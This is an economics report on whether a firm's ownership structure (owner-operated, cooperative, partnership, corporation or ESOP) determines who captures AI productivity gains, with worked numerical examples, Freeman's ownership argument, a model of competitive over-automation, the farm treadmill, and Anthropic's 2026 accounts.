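# Whether Firm Ownership Structure Determines Who Captures AI Productivity Gains

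## Four ways of owning a firm, and where a productivity gain can go

A firm's ownership structure determines who has the final say and who keeps the money left after the firm has paid everyone it owes. Most firms in market economies follow one of a few patterns. One person may own a business and work in it. Investors own many of the largest companies and need not work in them. Workers sometimes own their firm together, and in professions such as law the senior practitioners usually own the firm and employ everyone else.

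Artificial intelligence (AI) has made these differences more important. It creates a productivity gain when it lets a firm's staff produce more output from the same inputs, or the same output at lower cost. Economists disagree about how much the firm's ownership determines who gets this gain. The evidence is mostly indirect, because few studies compare AI's effects by type of owner. Some of the disagreement also comes from loose use of the word "ownership".

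### What owners hold

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control the firm and the right to take its net earnings. Economists call the right to the earnings the residual claim, because it covers whatever is left after all contracted payments, such as salaries, rent and suppliers' invoices. If a firm spends 20,000 on an AI system that turns out to be useless, the staff still collect their pay and the holder of the residual claim is 20,000 poorer.

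Residual control is the right to decide whatever contracts and law leave open. An employment contract usually fixes pay and duties but rarely covers whether the firm will buy an AI system next year or what will happen to the hours the system saves, so whoever holds residual control decides those things.

The same people usually hold both rights because, Hansmann argues, those who control a firm but have no claim on its earnings have little incentive to increase them. But the rights can be separated. In a non-profit organisation, the people in control are not allowed to pay the earnings out to themselves. In a listed company with thousands of small shareholders, the shareholders elect the board, but they often have so little influence that the managers in effect appoint themselves. Hansmann still counts such shareholders as owners. This separation matters for AI gains because the person who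 decides how to use a gain may not be the person who receives it.

### The four forms, and one in between

An owner-operated business is a firm whose owner also works in it and runs it, with or without employees. A dentist with two assistants has one, and so does a freelance translator. Both rights belong to one person, so decisions don't require a vote.

In a worker cooperative, the workers hold both rights. Each member has one vote regardless of how much capital she put in, a rule that CECOP, the European confederation of worker cooperatives, treats as basic. Under the US criteria in the *Worker Cooperative Definition* (2015), worker-owners elect a majority of the board by one member, one vote, and receive most of the allocated earnings according to the work they contributed (their "patronage").

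Members' claim on the surplus is limited. According to CECOP, cooperatives split their surplus between extra pay for hours worked and "indivisible" reserves, a common fund that in some European countries members cannot share out even if they dissolve the business. In the Democracy at Work Institute and U.S. Federation of Worker Cooperatives' *State of the Sector of Worker Cooperatives and Democratic Workplaces 2025* (2025), only 64% of the firms surveyed had paid a patronage distribution at some point in the previous five years. In the same survey, 21% of workers were ordinary employees rather than members. Only 242 firms replied, too few to represent the sector fully, so these percentages are rough.

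Pérotin notes in *The Performance of Workers' Cooperatives* that members can take a good year's surplus as higher pay or as a profit share, whichever the tax rules favour. She cites a study of large and medium-sized Italian cooperatives in manufacturing and construction, whose 2007 profits would have been 13% higher if the accounts had counted as profit the pay rises that members approved once they knew the year's surplus. Comparing cooperatives with other firms by profit alone therefore understates what the cooperatives earned. Comparing them by labour share, the part of a firm's income that goes to workers, can also mislead, because the same gain raises that share in a cooperative and lowers it in a firm whose investors keep the money.

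A professional partnership is a firm, usually in law, accounting or consulting, whose senior practitioners own it and employ staff who have no share. Under the default rules in the New York State Senate's *Rules determining rights and duties of partners* (2014), partners share equally in whatever remains after all liabilities, have equal rights in management, and draw no salary for their work unless they agree otherwise. Many do, and Hansmann notes that leading law firms once commonly divided earnings strictly by age to avoid quarrels over who deserved what. If a young partner in such a firm had used AI to double her output, most of the gain would have gone to older partners. Associates and clerks have no claim to the profits under any of these arrangements.

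In a shareholder corporation, the owners are investors who vote and receive payouts in proportion to their shares and need not work at the firm. They have very little control over its daily operations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large US companies, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do.

The employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a US trust that holds company shares for employees, falls between the corporation and the cooperative. *Defining employee ownership* (Mackin, 2023) separates four meanings of employee ownership: compensation, investment, a retirement benefit and membership. Cooperatives offer membership, while an ESOP is legally a retirement plan, and employees are paid from their accounts mostly when they leave or retire. Employees often don't control the company. Its board appoints a trustee who legally owns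 the shares, according to the National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), a US non-profit. In private companies, the law requires an employee vote only on events such as a merger, a liquidation or the sale of substantially all the assets (NCEO, *What voting rights do ESOP participants have?*). It doesn't require a vote on layoffs or the purchase of new technology. A company can choose to give employees more voting rights, and in public companies they have the same votes as other shareholders.

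### Where a gain can go

Owners can take a gain as profit or leave it in the firm, which raises the value of what they own. Workers can receive it as higher pay, as shorter hours for the same pay, or as jobs that the firm would otherwise have cut. Customers receive it when prices fall or quality improves. The part of a cost saving that reaches them as lower prices is called pass-through. Suppliers, including the AI developer that builds and sells the model, can take some of the gain by charging more. The state takes a share of what the others receive, at tax rates that depend on how the law classifies the income. Italian tax law, for instance, treats the surplus that a cooperative pays its members as labour earnings (Benveniste 2025, *Buying Out the Means of Production*), but a shareholder's dividend as income from capital.

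Much of the argument concerns rent, which economists define as income above what is needed to keep a worker, owner or asset in its present use. If an accountant earns 80,000 and would stay for anything over 70,000, 10,000 of her pay is rent. Rent sharing happens when a firm passes part of its own rents to its workers as higher pay, which it can do even if they own no shares. It may have to if the workers are unionized or have knowledge that would be costly to replace.

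Employees can also depend on the firm. Hansmann argues that a firm can underpay employees who have spent years learning its clients and procedures, because that knowledge is worth little elsewhere. He gives this as one reason professionals own their firms, since there is then no separate owner to exploit their dependence. Ownership and bargaining power are therefore partial substitutes, and workers who lack one may still do well through the other.

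### One gain, four firms

Four hypothetical firms differ only in who owns them. Each has revenue of 1,000,000. Ten people work in each firm for 70,000 a year, so pay totals 700,000. The other 300,000 covers materials, premises and any profit the owners already made, and it stays the same throughout. Owners who work in the firm draw 70,000 for their work like everyone else.

Each firm now buys an AI system for 20,000 a year. The same ten people produce 12% more, and customers buy the extra output at the old price, so revenue rises by 120,000. After the AI bill, the gain is 100,000. Suppose instead that the firm buys a more powerful system at the same price, one that does all the work of two of the ten people. The firm cuts two jobs and keeps output the same, so output per person rises by 25%. That saves 140,000 in pay, or 120,000 after the AI bill. Before tax and any bargaining, the money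 goes as follows.

| Form | 100,000 from extra output | 120,000 from two lost jobs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-operated business (one owner, nine employees) | 100,000 to the owner | 120,000 to the owner; two employees lose 70,000 each | The owner |
| Worker cooperative (ten members) | 10,000 to each member | 15,000 to each of the eight who stay; two members lose 70,000 each | The members, one vote each, through the board they elect |
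| Professional partnership (two partners, eight staff) | 50,000 to each partner | 60,000 to each partner; two staff lose 70,000 each | The two partners |
| Shareholder corporation (ten employees, outside owners) | 100,000 to the shareholders | 120,000 to the shareholders; two employees lose 70,000 each | The board, or managers under its direction |

The column for extra output records only who has the first legal claim, so it can make ownership look more decisive than it is. If the corporation's ten employees win 30% of the gain through bargaining, each gets 3,000 more. If the cooperative puts 70,000 of its gain into indivisible reserves, its members also get 3,000 each. Pay then rises equally in both firms, though the cooperative's workers are still better placed because they decide how to use the reserves.

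In the version with lost jobs, control of the firm matters more than the claim on its profits. The owner, the partners and the shareholders all gain from the cuts, and none of them loses a job. Each dismissed worker loses 70,000 a year until she finds equivalent work, but the people who decide on the cuts don't have to take that loss into account.

Cooperative members do have to count the loss to the two who leave. If those two find no other work in the first year, the members as a group are worse off, because the eight who stay gain 120,000 between them and the two who leave lose 140,000. A member who doesn't know whether she will be one of the two has an 80% chance of gaining 15,000 and a 20% chance of losing 70,000. Her expected loss is 2,000, so she should vote against the change. But if everyone knows in advance which two jobs will go, eight of the ten members each expect to gain 15,000,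 and one member, one vote does not protect the other two.

The cooperative could instead keep all ten members and have each work a fifth less, because with the more powerful system eight people's hours are enough for the old output. Paying for the AI system would lower each member's pay from 70,000 to 68,000, but their hourly pay would rise by about 21%. The workers would then receive the gain as time off. An outside owner could offer the same deal but would gain nothing from it.

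There is little evidence on whether cooperatives lay people off in practice. Benveniste reports, citing representatives of one large Italian cooperative association, that layoffs of existing staff are extremely rare after a worker buyout, in which the employees of a conventional firm buy it and run it as a cooperative. But people usually arrange buyouts to save jobs, so this is weak evidence about what a healthy cooperative would do after buying an AI system. If the two jobs belong to employees who are not members, the arithmetic is the same as in the partnership, and eight voting members gain 15,000 each at the expense of two people who cannot vote.

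If an ESOP trust held all the corporation's shares for the ten employees in equal amounts, the extra 100,000 would add roughly 10,000 to the value of each employee's holding, about what a cooperative member receives. However, each employee would get the money years later than a cooperative member, and would have no legal right to vote on whether her own job was one of the two cut.

### How large each form is

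The United States has no official count of owner-operated businesses, but several figures come close. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), using 2022 data, reports 36.2 million small businesses, meaning independent firms with fewer than 500 employees, of which 29.8 million had no employees. MBE Magazine's *America's Small Businesses Are Growing and Diverse Entrepreneurs Are Driving the Momentum* puts the number without employees above 30.4 million for 2023. Most of these are self-employed people, and the U.S. Census Bureau (2025) warns that the business may not be the owner's main source of income, so the total includes many side businesses.

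The 6.4 million small firms with employees matter more for how a gain is split between owner and staff. Small businesses employ 62.3 million people, 45.9% of the private-sector workforce. Most have few owners. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most U.S. Businesses Have Only One Owner*, an average of 59.2% of firms surveyed from 2017 to 2021 had a single owner and 36.3% had two to four. The survey does not establish whether those owners work in the business, but in a firm of six people they very likely do.

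A firm's legal form doesn't reliably show which type of ownership it has. The SBA Office of Advocacy reports that 55% of small employers are S corporations, a US tax status under which profits are taxed on the owners' own returns instead of at the firm. A plumber who employs four people through an S corporation still runs an owner-operated business for the purposes of this report.

The 21,041 large firms, with 500 or more employees, employ the remaining 54% of private-sector workers, about 73 million people by the same figures. Many of these firms, but not all, are shareholder corporations. About 54% of them file as ordinary corporations, others are partnerships, S corporations or non-profits, and some file under several forms at once.

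Professional partnerships are the hardest to measure. US partnerships filed 4.58 million tax returns for 2023 on behalf of 30.2 million partners (DeCarlo, Ozer-Gurbuz and Shumofsky, 2025, *Partnership Returns, Tax Year 2023*). These totals don't measure law and accounting firms, because half of the partnerships were in real estate and three in five had two partners or fewer.

Somewhere around 2.1 million employees, the active ESOP participants in private companies, have a large claim on their own firm through these plans. Total participation is much higher. NCEO's *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026) lists 6,609 plans at 6,411 companies in 2023, with 15.1 million participants. About 11 million of them are currently employed, or roughly one private-sector employee in twelve. But four-fifths of those 11 million work for publicly traded companies, where the employer's own shares make up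 only about 9% of plan holdings, compared with about 66% in private companies. Those shares are worth around $83,000 per participant in private companies and $13,000 in public ones.

Worker cooperatives employ far more people in Italy than in the United States. Benveniste counts 17,857 in Italy in 2021, with 441,897 workers, or 3% of the private sector, and cites a 2018 source for 364 in the United States, with 6,734 workers. More recently, the Democracy at Work Institute and U.S. Federation of Worker Cooperatives identified 820 American firms with an estimated 13,520 workers in 2024, and estimated the full total at about 1,300 firms and 16,000 workers. Both counts include "democratic workplaces", which involve employees in decisions without necessarily being cooperatives, and a few very large drivers' cooperatives account for much of the recent growth in workers. Even the higher estimate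 amounts to one cooperative worker for every 8,500 private-sector employees. Evidence on how cooperatives divide gains will therefore come mainly from Europe, and from firms that adopted older technologies.

### Three answers to the question

If the table above included everything that mattered, ownership would determine who captures the gains from AI. A society that wanted workers to receive more of those gains would then need more workers to hold the residual claim and, to protect their jobs, residual control as well. People who take this view accept that wages and prices matter, but they think the two rights determine most of what remains.

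The example assumes that prices and the AI bill stay the same. If competitors buy the same system and prices fall by just under 9%, or if the developer raises its charge from 20,000 to 120,000, the 100,000 disappears in all four firms. The main rival view is therefore that competition and scarcity determine who captures the gain, that it goes to whoever supplies something others need and cannot easily get elsewhere, and that ownership only divides what the market leaves inside the firm.

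Technology may also shape who owns firms in the first place. Hansmann argues that firms tend to end up with the owners who can run them at the lowest total cost, including the costs of contracting with everyone else. When technology changes those costs, ownership tends to change too. Stock exchanges, for example, were long cooperatives of the brokers who traded on them, and many converted to investor ownership after new trading technology increased competition. If AI does something similar to law firms or small shops, its larger effect will be on how many firms of each form survive, rather than on how each form divides its gains.

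These views lead to different predictions. If ownership determines who captures the gains, firms with the same technology and customers but different owners should pay their workers differently and cut different numbers of jobs. If competition and scarcity determine it, those differences should shrink as markets become more competitive. If technology determines which forms of ownership survive, the mix of forms should shift after a major new technology arrives, even if no individual firm changes how it shares gains.

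## The view that ownership decides who gains

The best-known version of the ownership view comes from the Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman, in *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2014). He uses "robot" for any machine or program that can do a person's work, and argues that however fast such technology improves, its effect on people depends mainly on who owns it. For example, a machine might be able to replace you at work and earn what you earn. If you own it, you keep your income and get your time back. If somebody else owns it, they collect that income and you have to look for a new job, probably at lower pay.

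### Freeman's three laws

Freeman later set out the mechanism as three laws. In *The Future of Work*, the laws are that machines become better substitutes for people, that they become cheaper, and that wages therefore fall in the occupations they enter. In *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, Freeman (2018) replaces the law about wages with one stating that the technology's effect on incomes depends on who owns it.

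A numerical example connects the two versions. A claims clerk earns 70,000 a year, and an AI system that does the same work costs 100,000, so the firm keeps the clerk. If the price of the system falls to 30,000, the firm has no reason to pay her more than that. If she accepts the lower pay, the firm's owner gains 40,000 a year without buying anything. If she leaves and the firm rents the system, the firm's owner gains the same 40,000. The supplier receives the other 30,000 and, if running the system costs 5,000, keeps 25,000. The owners of the firm and the supplier then receive 65,000 of the clerk's former 70,000, provided that customers go on paying the same prices. Had she owned both the firm and the system, she would have kept the 65,000 without working.

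Freeman, like most economists, expects people to keep working even beside machines that outperform them at everything. In his example in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard economist Richard Freeman on the risks of robotization of the economy* (2016), a robot is twice as good as a person at driving but only 50% better at picking blueberries. Output is highest when the robots drive and the people pick, so everyone has a job, but picking blueberries may not pay well.

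Freeman takes a more serious reply from Herbert Simon's work of the 1960s. Simon showed that labour-saving technology raises wages as long as the supply of machines can grow more easily than the supply of workers, because people then become the scarce input. Consistent with this, returns to capital have stayed roughly constant over the long run while real wages have risen. Freeman answers that Simon's result depends on machines not being perfect substitutes for people. A machine that is a perfect substitute adds to the supply of labour just as another worker would, and so pushes wages down.

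The evidence that automation lowers wages is mixed. Freeman cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered wages in a US local labour market by 0.25 to 0.5%, but also Graetz and Michaels, who found that wages across 17 countries grew faster in the industries that added more robots. Neither study compared firms with different owners, so they don't test whether ownership decides who gains. Broader trends are at least consistent with that claim. Labour's share of national income fell in 26 of 30 rich countries between 1990 and 2009, and Helmer and Johnson (2026) put the US share at its lowest in at least 75 years. McRitchie (2026), in *Ownership*, reports that the richest 1% of Americans hold 50.9% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares. If AI moves income from wages to profits, about half of what reaches shareholders will go to that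 1%.

### Spreading the stakes

Freeman proposes that workers earn a substantial part of their income from capital. He prefers employee ownership, which he defines loosely enough to include share trusts, stock options and profit sharing. Governments could encourage it by giving such firms better tax treatment and preference in public contracts. They could also limit tax deductions for stock options and profit sharing to schemes that cover every employee.

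In 2014 Freeman rejected the alternatives to wider ownership as unrealistic, because unions had become too weak to win workers a share of the gains and governments were short of money for redistribution. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, disagrees. US productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, and most people's wages rose quickly, which Baker credits mainly to unions. Workers owned rather little of American business at the time, so the period counts against the view that ownership alone decides who gains. Freeman responds that the machines of those years mostly replaced hard physical work and left the better-paid thinking to people. But Freeman (2021), in *Ownership Cures for Inequality*, also moves towards Baker's position by proposing to make collective bargaining easier for workers as well as widening ownership.

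By Freeman's own figures, employee ownership and profit sharing would not make up for a large fall in wages. Among US workers who held their employer's stock in 2014, the median holding was worth 23% of a year's salary, so a 5% annual rise in the stock would add about 1% to pay. Profit sharing and similar bonuses added 4 to 5% to the earnings of the median recipient. Freeman estimates that extending all these schemes more widely might raise median income by 5% or so. He therefore also wants workers to own more of the whole economy through pension funds, and through public funds that invest on behalf of citizens. Pension funds have fallen short of such hopes before. In 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that workers would own at least half of US company equity through them by 1985, but the proportion settled a little above 35%.

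Joseph Blasi of Rutgers University, who has studied employee ownership for decades, applies this argument to AI. In the ImpactAlpha interview *Joseph Blasi*, he criticises some advocates for being attached to majority or 100% employee-owned companies. He says a plan holding 3% of ExxonMobil can be worth several hundred thousand dollars to the average employee there. He wants the companies that dominate AI and its infrastructure to give equity to all their employees, as a condition of using the electricity grid and the internet.

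For everyone else, Blasi proposes "homestead stakes", named after the 1862 law that gave settlers public land. State and federal funds would buy shares in AI companies and infrastructure, largely with borrowed money, and pay out the dividends and some of the capital gains. Taxes on the AI industry's use of electricity, internet and real estate would provide more money, and states would ask companies to issue 1% of their equity to the fund in stock options each year. Blasi argues that citizens should be able to build wealth by borrowing to invest, as rich people already do. This works as long as the assets earn more than the interest. If AI shares fell sharply, the funds would still owe the debt.

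Other writers on both the left and the right have since joined in. In June 2026, President Trump suggested that the government might take stakes in AI companies (Nolan 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*).

### Job and savings in the same firm

A worker who owns shares in her employer can lose her job and her savings at the same time. Blasi, Kruse and the portfolio theorist Harry Markowitz estimated in 2010 that workers with plausible attitudes to risk should keep no more than 10 to 15% of their assets in their own firm.

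AI makes this harder to judge, because a worker's shares offset little of her loss if her own firm automates her job, and make her loss much larger if a competitor's AI makes the firm fail. Suppose she earns $70,000 and holds $83,000 of her employer's stock, the average in private-company ESOPs. If her firm automates her job and its shares rise by a fifth as a result, she gains $16,600 on her stock, or not quite three months' pay. If a competitor automates first and drives the firm out of business, she loses the $83,000 as well as her job.

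Freeman replies that the 10 to 15% limit may be too cautious, since firms with employee ownership go bankrupt less often and lay off fewer people. McRitchie cites survey data in which 0.4% of employee owners reported a layoff in the previous year, compared with 7.5% of other workers. He accepts that selection explains some of the gap. Some of it may also arise because people who lost a job last year have probably joined their current employer recently and had little time to acquire its stock.

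Jack Moriarty, writing for American Compass, a US think tank, has a better reply. Workers in an ESOP usually put in no money of their own, and the shares typically come on top of a separate, diversified retirement plan. A worker who gets shares for free has little reason to complain that they are all in one company. But the shares are free only if the firm would not otherwise have paid her more, and the evidence on pay is mixed. Benveniste found that base wages fell by 9% after Italian worker buyouts, although profit-based payments made up the difference. Even free shares don't protect her much against losing her job.

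### Who the employer's shares leave out

Owning the firm that uses AI is different from owning the AI. In Freeman's example of a driverless taxi, the taxi company, the company that wrote the driving software and the company that built the sensors all make money. Drivers who owned the taxi company would have a claim only on its profits. If the software company charged enough to take the whole gain, the drivers' shares would give them none of it.

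Owning the AI may not be enough either. In Freeman's thought experiment, the machine earns what the worker used to earn, but by his own laws machines get cheaper. In the clerk's case, competition among suppliers could push the price of the system from 30,000 down to its running cost of 5,000. The owner would then earn almost nothing from it, and the gain would go to the firms that rent it or to their customers. So owning the machine pays well only if other people can't easily supply one just as good. Freeman says little about this condition, and the ownership view is weaker without it.

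Employee ownership also leaves out people who have already lost their jobs. Because an ESOP pays workers out when they leave, a clerk who loses their job to AI this year has no claim on the profits of later years. Paolo Natali, in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, but that they are hard to organise because their jobs disappear before they see themselves as a group. Others lose without having worked for a firm that automates. Freeman expects displaced workers to look for jobs in occupations that machines have not yet entered, which would lower pay there too. A care worker whose wages fall for this reason gains nothing from owning shares in a care home.

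Blasi's funds come closer to reaching these people, since anyone could receive a payment. But he would begin by paying retirees whose jobs AI affected, then workers near retirement, and then provide a "baby bond" for young children. An unemployed 35-year-old translator is in none of these groups, though Blasi expects the programme to widen over time.

### Why shares may not slow the layoffs

Another problem is that giving workers a share of the profits may do little to change how many jobs firms cut. Economists showed why in 2026 with a model of competing firms.

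Suppose seven identical firms split a market's sales equally. Each pays workers 100 per task. AI can do a task for 30, which saves the firm 70. The worker who did the task finds other income of 30, so she loses 70. Workers spend half their income in this market, so total sales fall by 35. The firm that automated the task loses only a seventh of that, or 5, and its six rivals lose the other 30.

Automation also becomes harder as it spreads through a firm. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into each task rises steadily from 0 for the first task to 100 for the last. Each firm automates until that cost reaches 65, which is the saving of 70 minus its own lost sales of 5, so it stops after 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full 35 in lost sales and stop at 35%.

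Let *s* be the saving per task, *ℓ* the market's lost sales per task, *N* the number of firms and *k* the cost of fitting AI into the last task. Each firm automates (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the best share for all firms together is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, grows with the number of firms.

Owners lose from this as well as workers. Compared with no automation, each firm gains about 6.1 per task when all firms stop at 35%, but only 1.6 when all go to 65%. Firms can understand this and automate anyway, because a firm that held back alone wouldn't fix the problem. It would give up its own savings and still lose the customers its rivals had laid off.

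If workers receive a share of profits, a fall in sales reduces their profit income as well as their wages, and they cut their spending further. Each firm therefore bears more of the damage from its own layoffs. If workers receive a share *ε* of profits and spend a fraction *λ* of their income in the market, each firm acts as if its market had only *N* − *λε*(*N* − 1) firms, including itself. With half of all profits going to workers, the lost sales that a firm counts rise from 5 to about 6.4 per task, and it automates 64% of tasks instead of 65%. With all profits going to workers, it automates 61%, still far above 35%. The model's third proposition is that worker equity narrows the gap but closes it only if workers receive all profits and spend all their income in the same market.

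In the model, firms would not choose to share profits to raise their own sales. A firm that gives its workers 100 of profit gets back about 7 in extra sales, because the workers spend half of it in the market and six-sevenths of that spending goes to rivals. Many real firms share profits to motivate staff or save tax, but the model does not include those reasons.

The result is narrower than it may look, because "equity" in the model means only a share of the money. Workers get part of the residual claim but no residual control, and managers still maximise profit. In an extension of the model, a worker cooperative that counted its members' losses, like the one in the four-firm example, would weigh the 70 that a displaced member loses against the saving of 70 and cut no jobs, unless a majority outvoted the people affected. Its six rivals would still cut jobs, and its sales would fall with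 theirs.

The model also depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If they moved into better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too little. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be clear evidence for the model, but when the model appeared, AI had not yet displaced enough workers to test this.

### What diversified stakes can and cannot fix

Defenders of the ownership view can accept most of this. Blasi doesn't offer his funds as a way to prevent layoffs, and Freeman would be glad to see machines do more of the work if everyone shared the proceeds. Both already consider ownership beyond the worker's own employer. A broad fund survives the collapse of a single firm, and it can hold shares in the company that sells the AI as well as the firms that use it. *Unequal Ownership* (2025) adds that wider share ownership would give workers and consumers part of the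 excess profits that firms earn in markets with little competition. If a few suppliers end up controlling AI, a broad stake would matter most as a way to share those profits.

Diversifying workers' shareholdings does not solve the problem of too much automation. In the model, the firms' decisions depend on how much profit workers receive in total, so it makes no difference whether a worker holds shares in her own employer or in all seven firms. An owner who controlled all seven could limit automation to 35%, but could also raise prices.

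The larger difficulty is the size of the stakes. Norway's public fund, built on oil revenue, holds about $2.1 trillion, or roughly $375,000 per resident. A 5% return would give each resident about $19,000 a year, which is substantial but well short of the $70,000 the clerk earned. Alaska's fund pays each resident between $1,000 and $3,000 a year. The same stakes would pay more if AI greatly raised the return on capital, but most workers have far less than Norway's $375,000 per person.

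Freeman argues for new ownership policies now, while firms still need people to put AI to work, because AI may later work with little human help and wealth may be more concentrated. His argument about timing is sensible, but it also suggests that workers are more likely to get a stake while they still have something firms need.

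## The view that competition and scarcity decide, whoever owns the firm

Freeman's point is that workers do best while firms still need them. The rival view extends this to everyone involved in production. A productivity gain stays inside a firm only until its competitors can copy whatever produced it. Firms then undercut one another, and customers take most of the gain. Much of the rest goes to whoever supplies a scarce input that every firm needs, such as land, computing power or a rare skill.

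### What remains when every rival adopts

The ten-person firm in the earlier example gained 100,000 from AI because customers bought 12% more output at the old price. Suppose that every rival buys the same system and the price falls by 8% as they all try to sell more. Revenue is then 1,120,000 × 0.92, or 1,030,400. After 1,000,000 for wages, other costs and the owners' earlier profit, and 20,000 for the AI system, 10,400 remains. If the supplier raises its charge to 28,000, only 2,400 is left. That is 240 for each member of the cooperative, 1,200 for each of the two partners, or 2,400 for the owner-operator or for the shareholders together.

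At the old price the extra output was worth 120,000. It divides as follows.

| Situation | Customers | AI supplier | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this firm adopts | 0 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Every rival adopts | 89,600 | 20,000 | 10,400 |
| Every rival adopts and the supplier charges more | 89,600 | 28,000 | 2,400 |

In the second row, AI has cut unit cost by 8.9% and the price has fallen by 8%, so pass-through is about 90%. Each further 1% off the original price would cost the firm another 11,200.

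A firm that refused to adopt AI would do much worse, because it would sell its old output at the new price and take in 920,000, which is 80,000 less than before. So every firm adopts, even though adoption leaves it barely better off than it was before AI. This also strengthens the supplier's bargaining position. At the new price, the system brings in 110,400 more than going without it, so a firm would pay 60,000 for it if it had to, even though it would end up 29,600 worse off than before AI. Charges that high could not last with product prices so low, because firms that couldn't cover their costs would close. Competition from other suppliers would usually bring the charges down sooner.

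Competition also changes the outcome when AI does the work of two people and the cooperative shares out the saved hours. If rivals make the same saving and pass all of it on to customers, the price falls by 12% and revenue drops to 880,000. After other costs and the AI bill, 560,000 remains for pay, or 56,000 each. Hourly pay returns to its original level, so the members have in effect taken unpaid time off. Ownership still matters, even with no gain to divide, because the members can choose to share the lost hours instead of dismissing two people.

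### The farm treadmill

Farming is a good historical test of this view, because a farmer who owns her land and machines holds both the residual claim and residual control. *Reflections on Agricultural R&D, Productivity, and the Data Constraint* (Alston, 2017) reports that US farm output in 2007 was 2.7 times its 1949 level, with slightly fewer inputs, and attributes about $212 billion of the $330 billion of output in 2007 to productivity growth since 1949. Yet the farm population fell from 32.5 million in 1916 to 4.6 million in 2013.

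In the 1950s, the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane explained why farmers kept adopting technology that lowered their incomes. He called the process a "treadmill", which Levins (2001) describes in *An Essay on Farm Income*. The first farmers to adopt a new method cut their costs while the price of the crop stays the same, because they are too few to affect it. Their profits lead others to adopt it, total output rises and the price starts to fall. The average farmer then has to adopt the method just to maintain her income, and some farmers go out of business. *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) attributes the long decline in farm prices to supply generally growing faster than demand.

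In Cochrane's first version, consumers received the gain as cheaper food. He later concluded that government price supports would not let farmers keep the gain either, because they would use the extra income to bid up the price of land. Herdt and Cochrane (1966) model this formally in *Farm Land Prices and Farm Technological Advance*, where a farm offers more for land when it expects new technology and supported prices to raise its income.

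Levins illustrates the bidding with an acre that yields $300 of crops and costs $200 to farm, leaving $100 for the farmer and the landlord to split. One farmer offers $10 in rent, hoping to keep $90. Another will work for $80 and offers $20, and the bidding continues until someone settles for $20 and pays $80 in rent. If the price of corn rose, the landlord would get the increase too. A farmer who owned the acre would keep the $100, but $80 of it would be her income as a landowner.

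The figures only partly fit this account. Levins reports that net farm income in 1997 was less than three times its 1951 level, while the income of landlords who did not farm had risen tenfold. But there were far fewer farmers in 1997, so income per farmer grew faster than these totals imply. Alston's estimates for farm subsidies in 2006 also suggest that landlords do not take everything above a bare living. He calculates that of each dollar the government spent, farmers received about 50 cents, landlords 25 and consumers 20. This money came from subsidies rather than technology, but it is the kind of extra income that Cochrane expected farmers to pass on to landowners.

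Competition alone did not determine which farmers went out of business, since those who could not borrow could not buy new machines. The share of US farm operators who were Black fell from 14% in 1920 to 4% in 1969, and *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) links the decline to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance.

Levins blames farmers' low incomes on their competition with one another, and thinks they could keep more if they decided together about technology and rents. Cochrane had proposed marketing quotas to limit what each farmer could sell, but Congress never enacted them. Worker cooperatives that competed for the same customers would face the same problem.

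Owning the scarce input would work better, but workers may not keep it. Over 40% of US farmland was rented when Levins wrote, much of it from people who had inherited it and moved to town. He compares this with an employee-owned company whose founders retire but keep their shares. Newcomers then work for wages, and the retired founders gain by keeping those wages low. Worker cooperatives reduce this risk by giving votes only to people who work there.

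### How much innovators keep

Farming has an unusually large number of small sellers, so it may overstate how quickly gains reach customers elsewhere. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated what US firms earn by keeping the returns on their own innovations, both across the non-farm business economy and in major industries. He concluded that these "Schumpeterian profits" were a tiny fraction of the value that new technology creates for society. His 2004 version of the study put the fraction at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001, with most of the value going to consumers.

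This is strong evidence against the idea that owners keep most of the value of technological progress over the long run. It is much weaker evidence about the first few years. Suppose an innovation is worth 100,000 a year for 50 years, and the firm behind it keeps all of that value for one year before rivals copy it. The firm has kept only 2% of the total, but during that year it mattered a great deal whether the 100,000 went to shareholders or workers. Nordhaus also measured what innovators keep, and a firm that buys an AI system available to everyone has less protection from copying than a firm that invented something.

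### Whether AI developers keep the gain

AI developers are the obvious candidates for the landlord's role, because the firms that deploy AI compete with one another but rely on a few suppliers. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which published its accounts in 2026 before listing its shares. In the table, the second- and third-quarter results come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the first-quarter revenue comes from Fortune (2026). The first-quarter expenses and operating loss are the nine-month totals in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) minus the figures for the later two quarters.

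| 2026, billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 6.4 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 17.5 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in two quarters, but almost none of it remained as operating profit. Its net loss was far larger, mostly because the accounting value of its convertible notes changed. More than half of its expenses over the nine months were for computing and infrastructure. Figures from Sacra, an investor-research site, imply that these costs took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Anthropic attributed the increase to $5 billion of short-term computing deals, which cost significantly more than capacity it had booked years ahead. Buyers pay such premiums when computing power is scarce.

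The company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $68 billion. On these numbers, much of what deploying firms pay for Claude goes to the companies that provide the computing.

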